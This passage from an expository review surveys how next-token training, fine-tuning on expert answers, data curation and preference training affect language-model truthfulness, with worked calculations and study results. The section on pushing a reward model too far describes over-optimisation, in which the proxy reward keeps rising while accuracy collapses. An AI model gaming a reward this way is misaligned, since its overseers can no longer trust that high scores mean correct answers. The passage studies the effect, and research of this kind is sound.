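Small synthetic corpora let a researcher change one property of the errors while keeping the rest of the text nearly the same, so a difference in the model's answers can be traced to that property. A single counterexample is also enough to refute the claim that next-token training always favours the truth. These experiments can't be used to estimate how often a large model will be wrong, because nobody knows what proportion of errors on the web are scattered rather than shared. The size of an effect may not carry over from one model to another either. In Krestnikov's tests with random errors, a Qwen3-style model of 418 million parameters gave correct solutions a 56.8% share, while a GPT-2-style model of nearly the same size gave them 51.2%.

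*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) examines real errors in larger models. The European Union sometimes publishes a law with a mistake and later issues the correction as a separate document. In one public dataset of legal training text, 95.5% of the 2,082 passages that Gracia could check still had the original mistake. These mistakes appear in formal, official text, so style and spelling don't reveal them.

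Gracia then asked five models with 7 to 235 billion parameters 59 questions about serious mistakes of this kind. More than half of the answers matched neither version of the law. Among those that matched one, 45% gave the mistaken version, and the rate did not clearly fall with model size. A model said it did not know in only one of the 295 answers. When Gracia showed the models both versions, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, close to chance. When Gracia labeled each version with its date and whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

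These results fit the finding that models don't filter out errors they can't recognise, but they don't establish the cause. We don't know how often each version appeared in the five models' training text, and a separate test found no sign that training on legal text made a model favour the mistakes. An AI model also did nearly all the reading and grading.

Gracia's labels were in the prompt, so the study doesn't show what labels in training text would do. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives some evidence from synthetic grade-school mathematics. Models became more accurate when their training text contained mistakes followed immediately by corrections, and they rarely made mistakes themselves even if the text had contained many. A model trained on such text learns to predict the correction after a mistake, whereas someone who reads only the original version of an EU law never sees the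 correction.

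## How well loss tracks accuracy in trained models

To measure how closely loss and accuracy move together in models trained on ordinary text, researchers compare the losses of many such models with their scores on the same benchmarks. Controlled experiments can't show how close this relationship is.

### Models with the same loss

In an influential early test, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on twelve benchmarks, including trivia, reading comprehension and school mathematics. On each benchmark, checkpoints with the same loss had about the same score, even when one came from a small model trained for a long time and the other from a large model trained briefly. On the trivia benchmark, the rank correlation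 between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score.

Scores on four of the twelve benchmarks stayed at chance until the loss fell to a threshold of about 2.2, then began to rise. The four were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to computer science), a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, which all scored close to chance on these four benchmarks, so a lower loss barely improved their scores.

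Fresh text is running short, so developers may train on the same text several times or have another model paraphrase it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared these methods in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, using models with 14 to 600 million parameters. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss on held-out text, the runs with repeated and paraphrased text fell on a single curve. They concluded that loss predicts capability regardless of the training setting.

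The researchers tested small models, which score near chance on harder tests, such as writing programs. For those tests, they measured the loss on the reference answer instead of accuracy. Models with a lower loss on general text also had a lower loss on the reference answers, but this doesn't show that these models answer more of the hard questions correctly.

In both studies, the models in each main comparison were trained on the same text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that training text has the largest influence on how loss on one kind of text relates to loss on another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss closely tracks capability when the training text stays fixed, even if the model's size, design or tokenizer changes. Models trained on different text can have the same loss but very different scores.

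Even a near-perfect correlation between loss and accuracy across models doesn't establish that lowering the loss causes better answers. Each later checkpoint in a training run has been trained on more text, which can improve both prediction and answers. A developer who lowers the loss in some other way may not get the same improvement in answers. The correlation also concerns average scores, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular answer will improve. If most of the benchmark's questions are ones that writers usually get right, we can't assume the correlation holds for questions they usually get wrong.

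### Benchmarks that break the pattern

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly enough on only 18 of them (39%) to predict a larger model's score from the losses and scores of smaller ones. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, varied erratically, showed no trend, fell, or changed direction. Tasks with sudden jumps still improved, so the 39% figure measures how often improvement was predictable rather than how often lower loss came with better answers.

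The relationship between loss and accuracy also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a benchmark of questions asked in conversation. At the same loss, the RedPajama models seemed better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed better when it was measured on computer code. The relationship can also vary with experimental details. Accuracy on a commonsense benchmark improved steadily as loss fell in one study, but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer choices.

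*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large model whose developers used loss on held-out training documents to choose the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each update to its parameters. Halving that batch size should not have helped, but it significantly improved scores on ten of 59 benchmarks and lowered them on one. When the developers ranked models by this loss, the agreement with the ranking by benchmark score was only 42%. Agreement rose to 87% when they measured loss on selected web documents instead, 93% on benchmark data and 94% on selected code. They had picked the code because it agreed with programming benchmarks, so the 94% partly reflects that choice.

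Some disagreements between loss and accuracy are noise. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably from one checkpoint to the next, especially in small models, while the loss on answers changed more smoothly. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared eight models of 150 million parameters. All seven with a lower loss than the baseline also had a higher average accuracy, but the model with the lowest loss, 3.792, scored 42.9%, while one with a loss of 3.870 scored 43.3%. This gap of 0.4 percentage points is weak evidence of a real reversal, since scores on one of the five benchmarks ranged only from 25.1% to 26.2%, barely above chance.

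### How the average can improve while an answer gets worse

Loss can correlate closely with accuracy and still have exceptions because, as in the star-graph task, a single token can decide whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in every hundred determines whether a fact is correct. If the loss on each of the other 99 falls by 0.02 nats and the loss on that one rises by 1 nat, the average loss falls by about 0.01 nats, but the probability of the correct token drops to 37% of what it was.

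Accuracy also changes in steps. If a question has two possible answers and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.10 to 0.45, the loss on that answer falls from 2.303 to 0.799 nats, but greedy decoding still gives the wrong answer. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the loss by only 0.04 nats but makes the greedy answer correct.

Steps of this kind don't fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found. On the two exams, the probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about the same threshold, even though it could have risen gradually before accuracy did. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, improved earlier, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random one has an average Brier score of 1.5, while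 a model that gives each option 25% has a better score of 0.75.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found a case in which one skill got worse while the average loss improved. They gave models sentences such as "After Ana and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the sensible continuation is Ana, the name that has appeared only once. They checked which name the model gave a higher probability. Early in the training of Pythia 160M, a small open model, the correct name was more probable in only 31.7% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy later recovered to nearly 100%. Over the period that included the dip, the loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68.

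The dip also appeared in all nine other training runs the researchers examined, which used different random starting points or text order. They traced it to parts of the network that copy the repeated name, which develop before another part begins to suppress it. Replacing the output of the copying parts with an average shifted the model towards the correct name. Copying recent names probably helps with much ordinary text, which would explain why the average loss improved. The effect on answers was limited, because at the low point the repeated name had a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%.

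### Lower loss before fine-tuning and worse answers after it

The best base model doesn't always produce the best model after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained base models that differed only in their amount of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on reasoning problems. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step.

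Han and colleagues found that in one group of billion-parameter models, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, 2.609. Models with weight decay of 0.3 and 1.0 had higher losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but were noticeably more accurate after fine-tuning. Lower loss still tended to go with better results across the models, although each group had at most ten. Higher weight decay also made information such as a text's topic easier to read from the model's internal activations, which may make later training more effective. The researchers caution that the benefit of a lower loss could outweigh this effect in very large models trained for much longer.

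Longer training can have a similar drawback. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, another billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving between 2.3 and 3 trillion training tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did about 2% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a benchmark of science questions and up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following. It performed about as well as a version trained on half as much text.

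To find out why, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the parameters of much smaller models. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained for longer, so fine-tuning may also disrupt more of what such models have learned. They did not see the decline in OLMo-7B when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and their experiments don't show whether it would appear with longer training.

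During fine-tuning, loss on held-out examples is a useful but inconsistent indicator of answer quality. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared runs that used the same model, data and training recipe. Runs with lower loss tended to produce answers that were judged better, with rank correlations between loss and judged quality ranging from −0.38 to −0.88.

### Popular falsehoods and faulty code

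A 2021 finding by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans became a standard example of better predictors giving worse answers. They wrote TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition, and found that the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. On similar trivia questions without a popular wrong answer, larger models did better, which suggests that they had learned the misconceptions along with the facts. The scoring also favored small models, because an uninformative answer could count as truthful.

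The trend with size has not held generally. DeepMind's Gopher, also from 2021, improved with size on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but it was much better after training on human feedback. Joshi and colleagues also used TruthfulQA to measure their improvement to Alpaca's answers. The original multiple-choice version is now a poor measure of truthfulness. In January 2025 the researcher Alex Turner reported that simple rules could pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question, and the benchmark's creators released a revised version that month.

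OpenAI's paper on Codex, a model trained on public code, reported that Codex wrote worse code when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs than when that code was correct. The gap grew with model size and remained when the prompt asked for correct code. A good predictor should behave this way, because a file with bugs is likely to contain more bugs, just as a document with false statements is likely to contain more of them.

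In 2023 Tuan Dinh and colleagues found the same weakness in other code models. The success rate of one 2-billion-parameter model fell by more than half when the unfinished program contained a single potential bug. These experiments mostly tested base models. Developers now also train coding assistants with rewards for code that passes tests, so the size of the effect in the older models is a poor guide to its size in current assistants.

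### Coverage

When a system draws many answers and checks them, the model only needs to give the right answer enough probability to appear among the samples. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that this is a better guide than loss to how well a base model will do in later stages. With p for the source distribution and q for the model, they define the coverage profile as

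$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the source's answers that are at least N times as likely under the source as under the model. Each such answer is a miss, so a lower share is better. For example, an answer with a probability of 40% under the source and 1% under the model is 40 times as likely under the source, so it is a miss at N = 10 but not at N = 100.

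Good coverage is enough for best-of-N selection to succeed if the scorer is perfect. Chen and colleagues prove that if Cov_M is at most ½ and the system draws at least 2M ln(1/ε) samples, its success rate is at most Cov_M + ε below the source's. For example, if the source is always correct and 5% of its answers are at most a tenth as likely under the model as under the source (Cov_10 = 0.05), 93 samples give a success rate of at least 94%.

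The proof that coverage is necessary is weaker. It shows only that, for any model and any N, best-of-N falls short of the source by at least half of Cov_2N under some definition of a correct answer. That definition counts exactly the poorly covered answers as correct. The model gives each of them at most 1/(2N) of the source's probability, so N draws can find them at most half as often as the source produces them. On a real task, best-of-N can still succeed if the poorly covered answers are only unusual wordings of an answer that the model often gives in other words.

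Loss limits coverage, but only loosely. For N of at least e, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\text{KL divergence}}{\ln N-1}$$

If the KL divergence over a whole answer is 1 nat, then at N = 100 the model misses at most 1/3.605, or 28%, of the source's answers. But token losses add up, so an extra loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. N would then have to be about 7 × 10⁴³ to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10%.

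KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio p/q, while the coverage profile measures how often that ratio is very large. One can therefore improve while the other gets worse, as Chen and colleagues showed with a path-finding task. Each graph had four valid paths, but the fine-tuning data included only one. A rule about odd and even numbers determined that path in 90% of graphs, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10%. The graph contained enough information to determine which rule applied, but this was too hard for the model to learn. Earlier training had given both rules equal weight. During fine-tuning, KL divergence fell throughout, but coverage improved at first and then got worse as the model lost the less common rule.

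A simplified calculation, limited to the two paths that the rules select, shows how this happens. It compares a model that gives each path 50% with one that matches the 90/10 mixture.

| Model's probabilities for the two paths | KL divergence (nats) | Right with 1 sample | At least one right in 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.325 | 82% | 95.7% |

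The model with the lower loss does much better with one attempt but worse with eight. This fits the experiment, in which KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. The model with the best coverage is therefore not always the best choice for someone who wants a single answer.

Next-token training can reach good coverage even when the KL divergence is very large. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the training text contains 500 trials. There is a 61% chance that the event never appears. If it doesn't, the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the model misses only 0.1% of what the source produces, whatever the value of N.

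The main theorem extends this idea to language models. If a model gives a training answer 1/100 of the probability the source gives it, the model's loss on that answer is 4.6 nats higher than the source's. A model with many such misses would usually fit the training text worse than the source does, so training should not select it. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can therefore improve with fewer examples than KL divergence needs, and without the same dependence on answer length. In a second graph experiment, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while coverage stayed about the same.

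The theorem assumes that the available models include one that matches the source and that training finds the best fit. Ordinary gradient descent may not find it. In a simplified class of models, the coverage of models trained this way could worsen with sequence length, and rescaling the updates removed the problem. The researchers propose choosing among checkpoints by comparing them in pairs on held-out answers and counting how often one gives an answer at least N times the probability that the other does. In the first graph experiment, this method picked better checkpoints for repeated sampling than choosing the lowest KL divergence.

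Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves that a model with small enough prediction error must put most of its probability on tokens that could plausibly come next. But if some texts name Canberra as Australia's capital and others name Sydney, both count as plausible, even though only Canberra is correct.

Coverage of the source has the same limitation. If only 10% of the source's answers are correct, a model that misses 1% of all the source's answers could miss up to 10% of the correct ones. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks also appears to need some coverage of correct answers, although Chen and colleagues say the minimum is unknown. For reasoning problems, their measure can be too strict because it treats two workings as different answers even when they reach the same result.

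## Training on expert-written answers

Developers can also change the text that a model learns to predict. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on questions paired with expert-written answers. They still use the next-token loss, but usually compute it only on the answer's tokens.

A model still minimizes expected loss by matching the source of its training text, which is now a group of experts. If the experts are right 95% of the time, a model that predicts their answers perfectly will also be right 95% of the time when its answers are sampled on similar questions.

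Fine-tuning on expert-written answers can move a model towards correct answers in two ways. It can make the model more likely to give a kind of answer it could already give (selection), or it can add facts or methods that the model lacked (teaching).

### Selecting answers the model can already give

Suppose a base model has learned to predict careful authors, who are right 95% of the time, and casual authors, who are right 60% of the time. If it gives a 20% probability to a careful author writing the next answer, its sampled answers are right 67% of the time:

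$$0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.60=0.67$$

If fine-tuning raises the probability of a careful author from 20% to 90%, accuracy rises to 91.5%, although the model has learned no new facts. This one change improves the answers to every question. A few examples might be enough to produce it, whereas the model would have to learn a thousand unrelated facts one by one.

Selecting careful authors can't by itself raise sampled accuracy above 95% in this example, because they make mistakes too. Greedy decoding can do better if their mistakes are scattered, but it doesn't help on questions that most of them get wrong. Real expert data also contain errors, as the corrections to FrontierMath showed.

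In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote the answers for 200 of them. Crowd workers rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and tended to prefer them to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In tests with a smaller model, using up to 16 times as many examples brought no improvement, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. The researchers concluded that models acquire almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them which format to use.

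These results fit the selection account, but the raters judged which answers they preferred and how helpful the answers were, not whether they were true. In one published conversation, the model mentioned Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon, then wrote a story about the landing in which Buzz Aldrin stepped out before him.

LIMA is also a case where loss was a poor guide to answer quality. As training continued, the loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, but so did ChatGPT's ratings of the model's own answers. The model may have become overconfident about exact wording, which raises the loss without making an answer less helpful. Zhou and colleagues chose the final checkpoint by hand.

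Fine-tuning on example answers can teach a model their style without their accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as at least equal to ChatGPT's. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. But accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 17% to 10% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for a 13-billion-parameter one, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and so could penalise conversational answers.

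An authoritative tone improves accuracy only if it makes the model predict what more careful authors would write. Otherwise the model uses the same tone for questions it can't answer, and non-experts may not notice the errors. One imitation model explained a machine-learning method in a well-organised list much like ChatGPT's, but the explanation was completely wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues had more success with 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of the benchmark. The same two models then scored 22% and 27%. A dataset this small can't contain much of the knowledge the benchmark tests, so most of this gain probably came from better use of knowledge already in the models.

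### Teaching facts that are new to the model

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning a model on correct answers it doesn't already know can teach it to make things up. In his examples, reported by The Decoder, a model that already knows *Star Wars* is science fiction learns to state what it knows when trained to give that answer, but a model that has never encountered the film *Solo* learns to answer without knowing when trained to name it as the spin-off about Han Solo.

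Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two possible results of training a model on an expert's answer that uses a fact the model doesn't know. The model may memorise that one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions, or it may generalise and learn to invent answers. As in the restaurant example, the answer depends on information the model doesn't have, in this case the expert's memory rather than the menu. The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this problem because they don't know which facts the model knows.

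One reader of Goldberg's essay objected, citing an OpenAI paper in which fine-tuned models hallucinated less than base models. Another objected, suggesting that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters might simply add the new facts to its knowledge.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model each question with ten prompts, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers each time. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classified the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts.

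The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts. If training stopped then, removing the unknown facts from the dataset made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had memorised every example, and the unknown facts had lowered its accuracy substantially. In the run with only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% at the end of training.

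Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted test accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the dataset is unknown facts, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the run with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on types of question that weren't in the fine-tuning data, but the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller in magnitude (−3.0).

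This supports Schulman's prediction that training on correct but unfamiliar answers leads a model to give more false ones, but it is weaker evidence for his explanation. The model answered every test question both at the early stop and at the end of training, so the extra errors were on questions it had previously got right, not ones it had declined to answer. A habit of guessing could cause this, but so could damage to the facts it had stored.

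In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They taught a small model the countries of many invented places. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes as names. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. They argue that a habit of guessing would have done similar damage in both cases, and conclude that learning a new fact interferes with stored facts about similar names.

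The experiment counts against a general habit of guessing, but it doesn't rule out a narrower one. A model could learn to guess only about places whose names look like the invented ones, and Milan looks more like Bergadena than like a random code. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models which have learned new facts give the new answers more probability even in unrelated contexts, a finding that fits either explanation.

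Whatever the cause, Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the damage. In an experiment with real facts, standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by about 15 percentage points. When they added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Standard fine-tuning did less damage on ordinary instruction data. Accuracy on a set of known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, while an AI judge preferred the model's answers 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8%.

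Schulman was also concerned with questions that the model can't answer, which Kaplan and colleagues' test of known facts leaves out. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues that addresses this concern more directly. It found that when fine-tuned models were asked unfamiliar questions, their responses resembled the responses to unfamiliar questions in their fine-tuning data. If those were confident answers, the models would guess, but developers can change the responses in the data.

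### Matching examples to what the model knows

Gekhman and colleagues tried this by replacing the answers to all unknown facts with "I don't know". When half the facts in the dataset were unknown, the resulting model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

Long answers are harder to treat this way, because one answer may mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split each training answer into separate claims and had another model write five questions about each factual claim. They kept the claim if the base model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. The other model then rewrote the answer without the rejected claims, or replaced it with a refusal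 if too little remained.

To test whether familiarity itself mattered, they trained Qwen3 4B on three versions of the data. All three had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but differed in their share of familiar facts. They then asked each trained model for 500 short biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims supported | Number of supported claims |
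|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse often. This result is better evidence for Schulman's argument than the loss of known facts. However, the comparison covers only one base model and one dataset, and the training answers also differed in how many claims they contained.

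The result also weakens Goldberg's claim that developers must use reinforcement learning to get truthful answers based on what a model has learned. Goldberg reasoned that nobody knows what a model has learned, but Becker and colleagues estimated it well enough by questioning the model.

The method makes answers less informative. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the original answers, the full method cut supported claims in the biographies from 5,061 to 2,561. Based on the reported percentages, unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

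Simpler approaches didn't work as well. Training on the base model's own unchecked answers brought no improvement, because those answers included guesses and falsehoods it had learned. With a much larger collection of ordinary training answers, still only 34.4% of the claims in the biographies were supported.

### Training on reasoning

An expert's final answer often leaves out the reasoning behind it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that if developers include this reasoning in the training text, the model learns to predict it as well as the conclusion. But good examples take a lot of work to write. Zhou and colleagues found even their thousand examples laborious to produce and said the approach would be hard to scale up.

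Many recent datasets therefore use step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, such as DeepSeek-R1. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on such data can give smaller models strong reasoning ability without reinforcement learning. Gudibande and colleagues had less success when they trained models to imitate ChatGPT. The likely reason for the difference is that a model can apply a method it has seen step by step to new problems, which it can't do with an isolated fact.

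*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) compared training on answers alone with training on reasoning and answers, using questions with conflicting evidence. Including the reasoning raised answer-quality scores by 11.6 percentage points for a Llama model and 16.8 for a Qwen model. It also made the models better at deciding when to refuse. The datasets with reasoning had 3–6% more examples, probably too few to explain the gains.

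Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions can still make it less accurate. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on the solutions supplied with a set of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Accuracy rose to 94.6% when they instead used correct solutions that the model had written itself. Their explanation is that the model's own solutions disturb its reasoning and response style less.

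*Weasel* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that carry out tasks on websites. Fine-tuning them on reasoning from another source sometimes made them perform worse. The researchers kept the expert's actions but had the model being trained write its own reasoning for them, which avoids training it on unfamiliar reasoning.

### Curating the pretraining text

Developers can also select better text before the base model is trained. Suppose careful authors wrote 20% of the available text, and a filter keeps 90% of their writing but only 10% of the casual authors' writing. Careful authors then wrote 69% of what remains. If the model assigns the two kinds of author probabilities that match those proportions, the accuracy of its sampled answers rises from 67% to 84%.

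The filter also discards 74% of the text, including any facts that only the discarded documents mention. A model trained on the rest would have to guess at those facts or decline to answer. Filters that rely on style to identify carefully written text would also keep errors in formal documents, such as the uncorrected EU laws that Gracia studied.

Rewriting can keep more of the content. Becker and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tan and colleagues that used a strong post-trained model to rewrite pretraining text. But a rewriting model can correct a false claim, rather than just reword it, only if it has learned the right answer or can look it up.

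Becker and colleagues consider further pretraining or document retrieval more suitable than fine-tuning for adding knowledge. Models usually need to see a fact many times to learn it reliably, and fine-tuning datasets are comparatively small. A developer who wants a model to know about *Solo* would do better to add many documents about the film than one question with its answer.

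## Training on human preferences

Many people can tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't have written either one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on such judgements. It rewards the kinds of answers that raters prefer, so it improves accuracy only to the extent that they prefer correct ones.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune GPT-3. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt in a larger set. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

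OpenAI used the comparisons to train a second network, called a reward model, which reads a question x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y). The loss for each comparison is

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where y_w is the answer the contractor preferred and y_l is the other one. This is a cross-entropy loss, like the one for next-token prediction, but the reward model predicts a rater's choice instead of a token. If two scores differ by 1, the reward model expects raters to prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other about as often, in 72.6% of comparisons.

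In the last step, OpenAI trained the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and β is the penalty weight. The penalty is there because the reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those the contractors ranked.

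### What ideal training would produce

The objective has an exact solution. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty weight, and the results are rescaled to sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers. To check the solution, we can rewrite the objective as β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

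Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer 60%. The rewards differ by 1 and the penalty weight is 0.5, so training multiplies the preferred answer's share by e², or 7.39. If raters prefer the correct answer, its probability rises to

$$\frac{0.4\times7.39}{0.4\times7.39+0.6}=0.83$$

If they prefer the wrong answer, its probability rises to

$$\frac{0.6\times7.39}{0.6\times7.39+0.4}=0.92$$

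and the correct answer is left with 8%. Truth affects the result only through the raters' preferences.

Raters who could improve a weak model may make a strong one worse. If the model starts with a 40% chance of answering each question correctly and the other numbers stay the same, training raises the average accuracy of sampled answers when raters prefer the correct answer on more than 42% of questions. If the model starts at 90%, raters have to prefer the correct answer on more than 80% of questions.

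### Pushing a reward model too far

A reward model can also misjudge what raters would approve. Suppose the correct answer has a starting probability of 40% and a reward of 1, and an ordinary wrong answer has a starting probability of 59.9% and a reward of 0. The remaining 0.1% goes to a strange wrong answer that raters would reject but the reward model scores at 3.

| Penalty weight | Average reward | Correct answer | Strange answer |
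|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 64% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 75% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 12% | 88% |

As the penalty weakens, the average reward keeps rising, but accuracy rises and then collapses.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. When they optimised language models against the small reward models, the scores from the small models kept rising, while those from the large model rose and then fell. Enlarging the small models and training them on more comparisons both reduced the problem. But the experiment measured simulated approval, so we can't use it to determine when real training starts to lower accuracy.

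### Fewer misconceptions, but more invented facts than fine-tuning alone

InstructGPT is a useful test because OpenAI published results for the base model, the model fine-tuned on example answers, and the model after preference training. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* and combine results from models of different sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned only | InstructGPT |
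|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Rate of invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |

Fine-tuning on example answers didn't help with the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, but preference training nearly doubled the score. People graded the written answers, so the shortcuts later found in the multiple-choice version can't explain the gain. The smallest InstructGPT model, however, did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size.

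The second measure covers tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should use only information from that text. InstructGPT invented facts less than half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the model that was only fine-tuned. The paper's summary gives InstructGPT a rate of 21%, which makes the increase over the fine-tuned model larger. Most accounts compare InstructGPT only with GPT-3, so they omit this increase.

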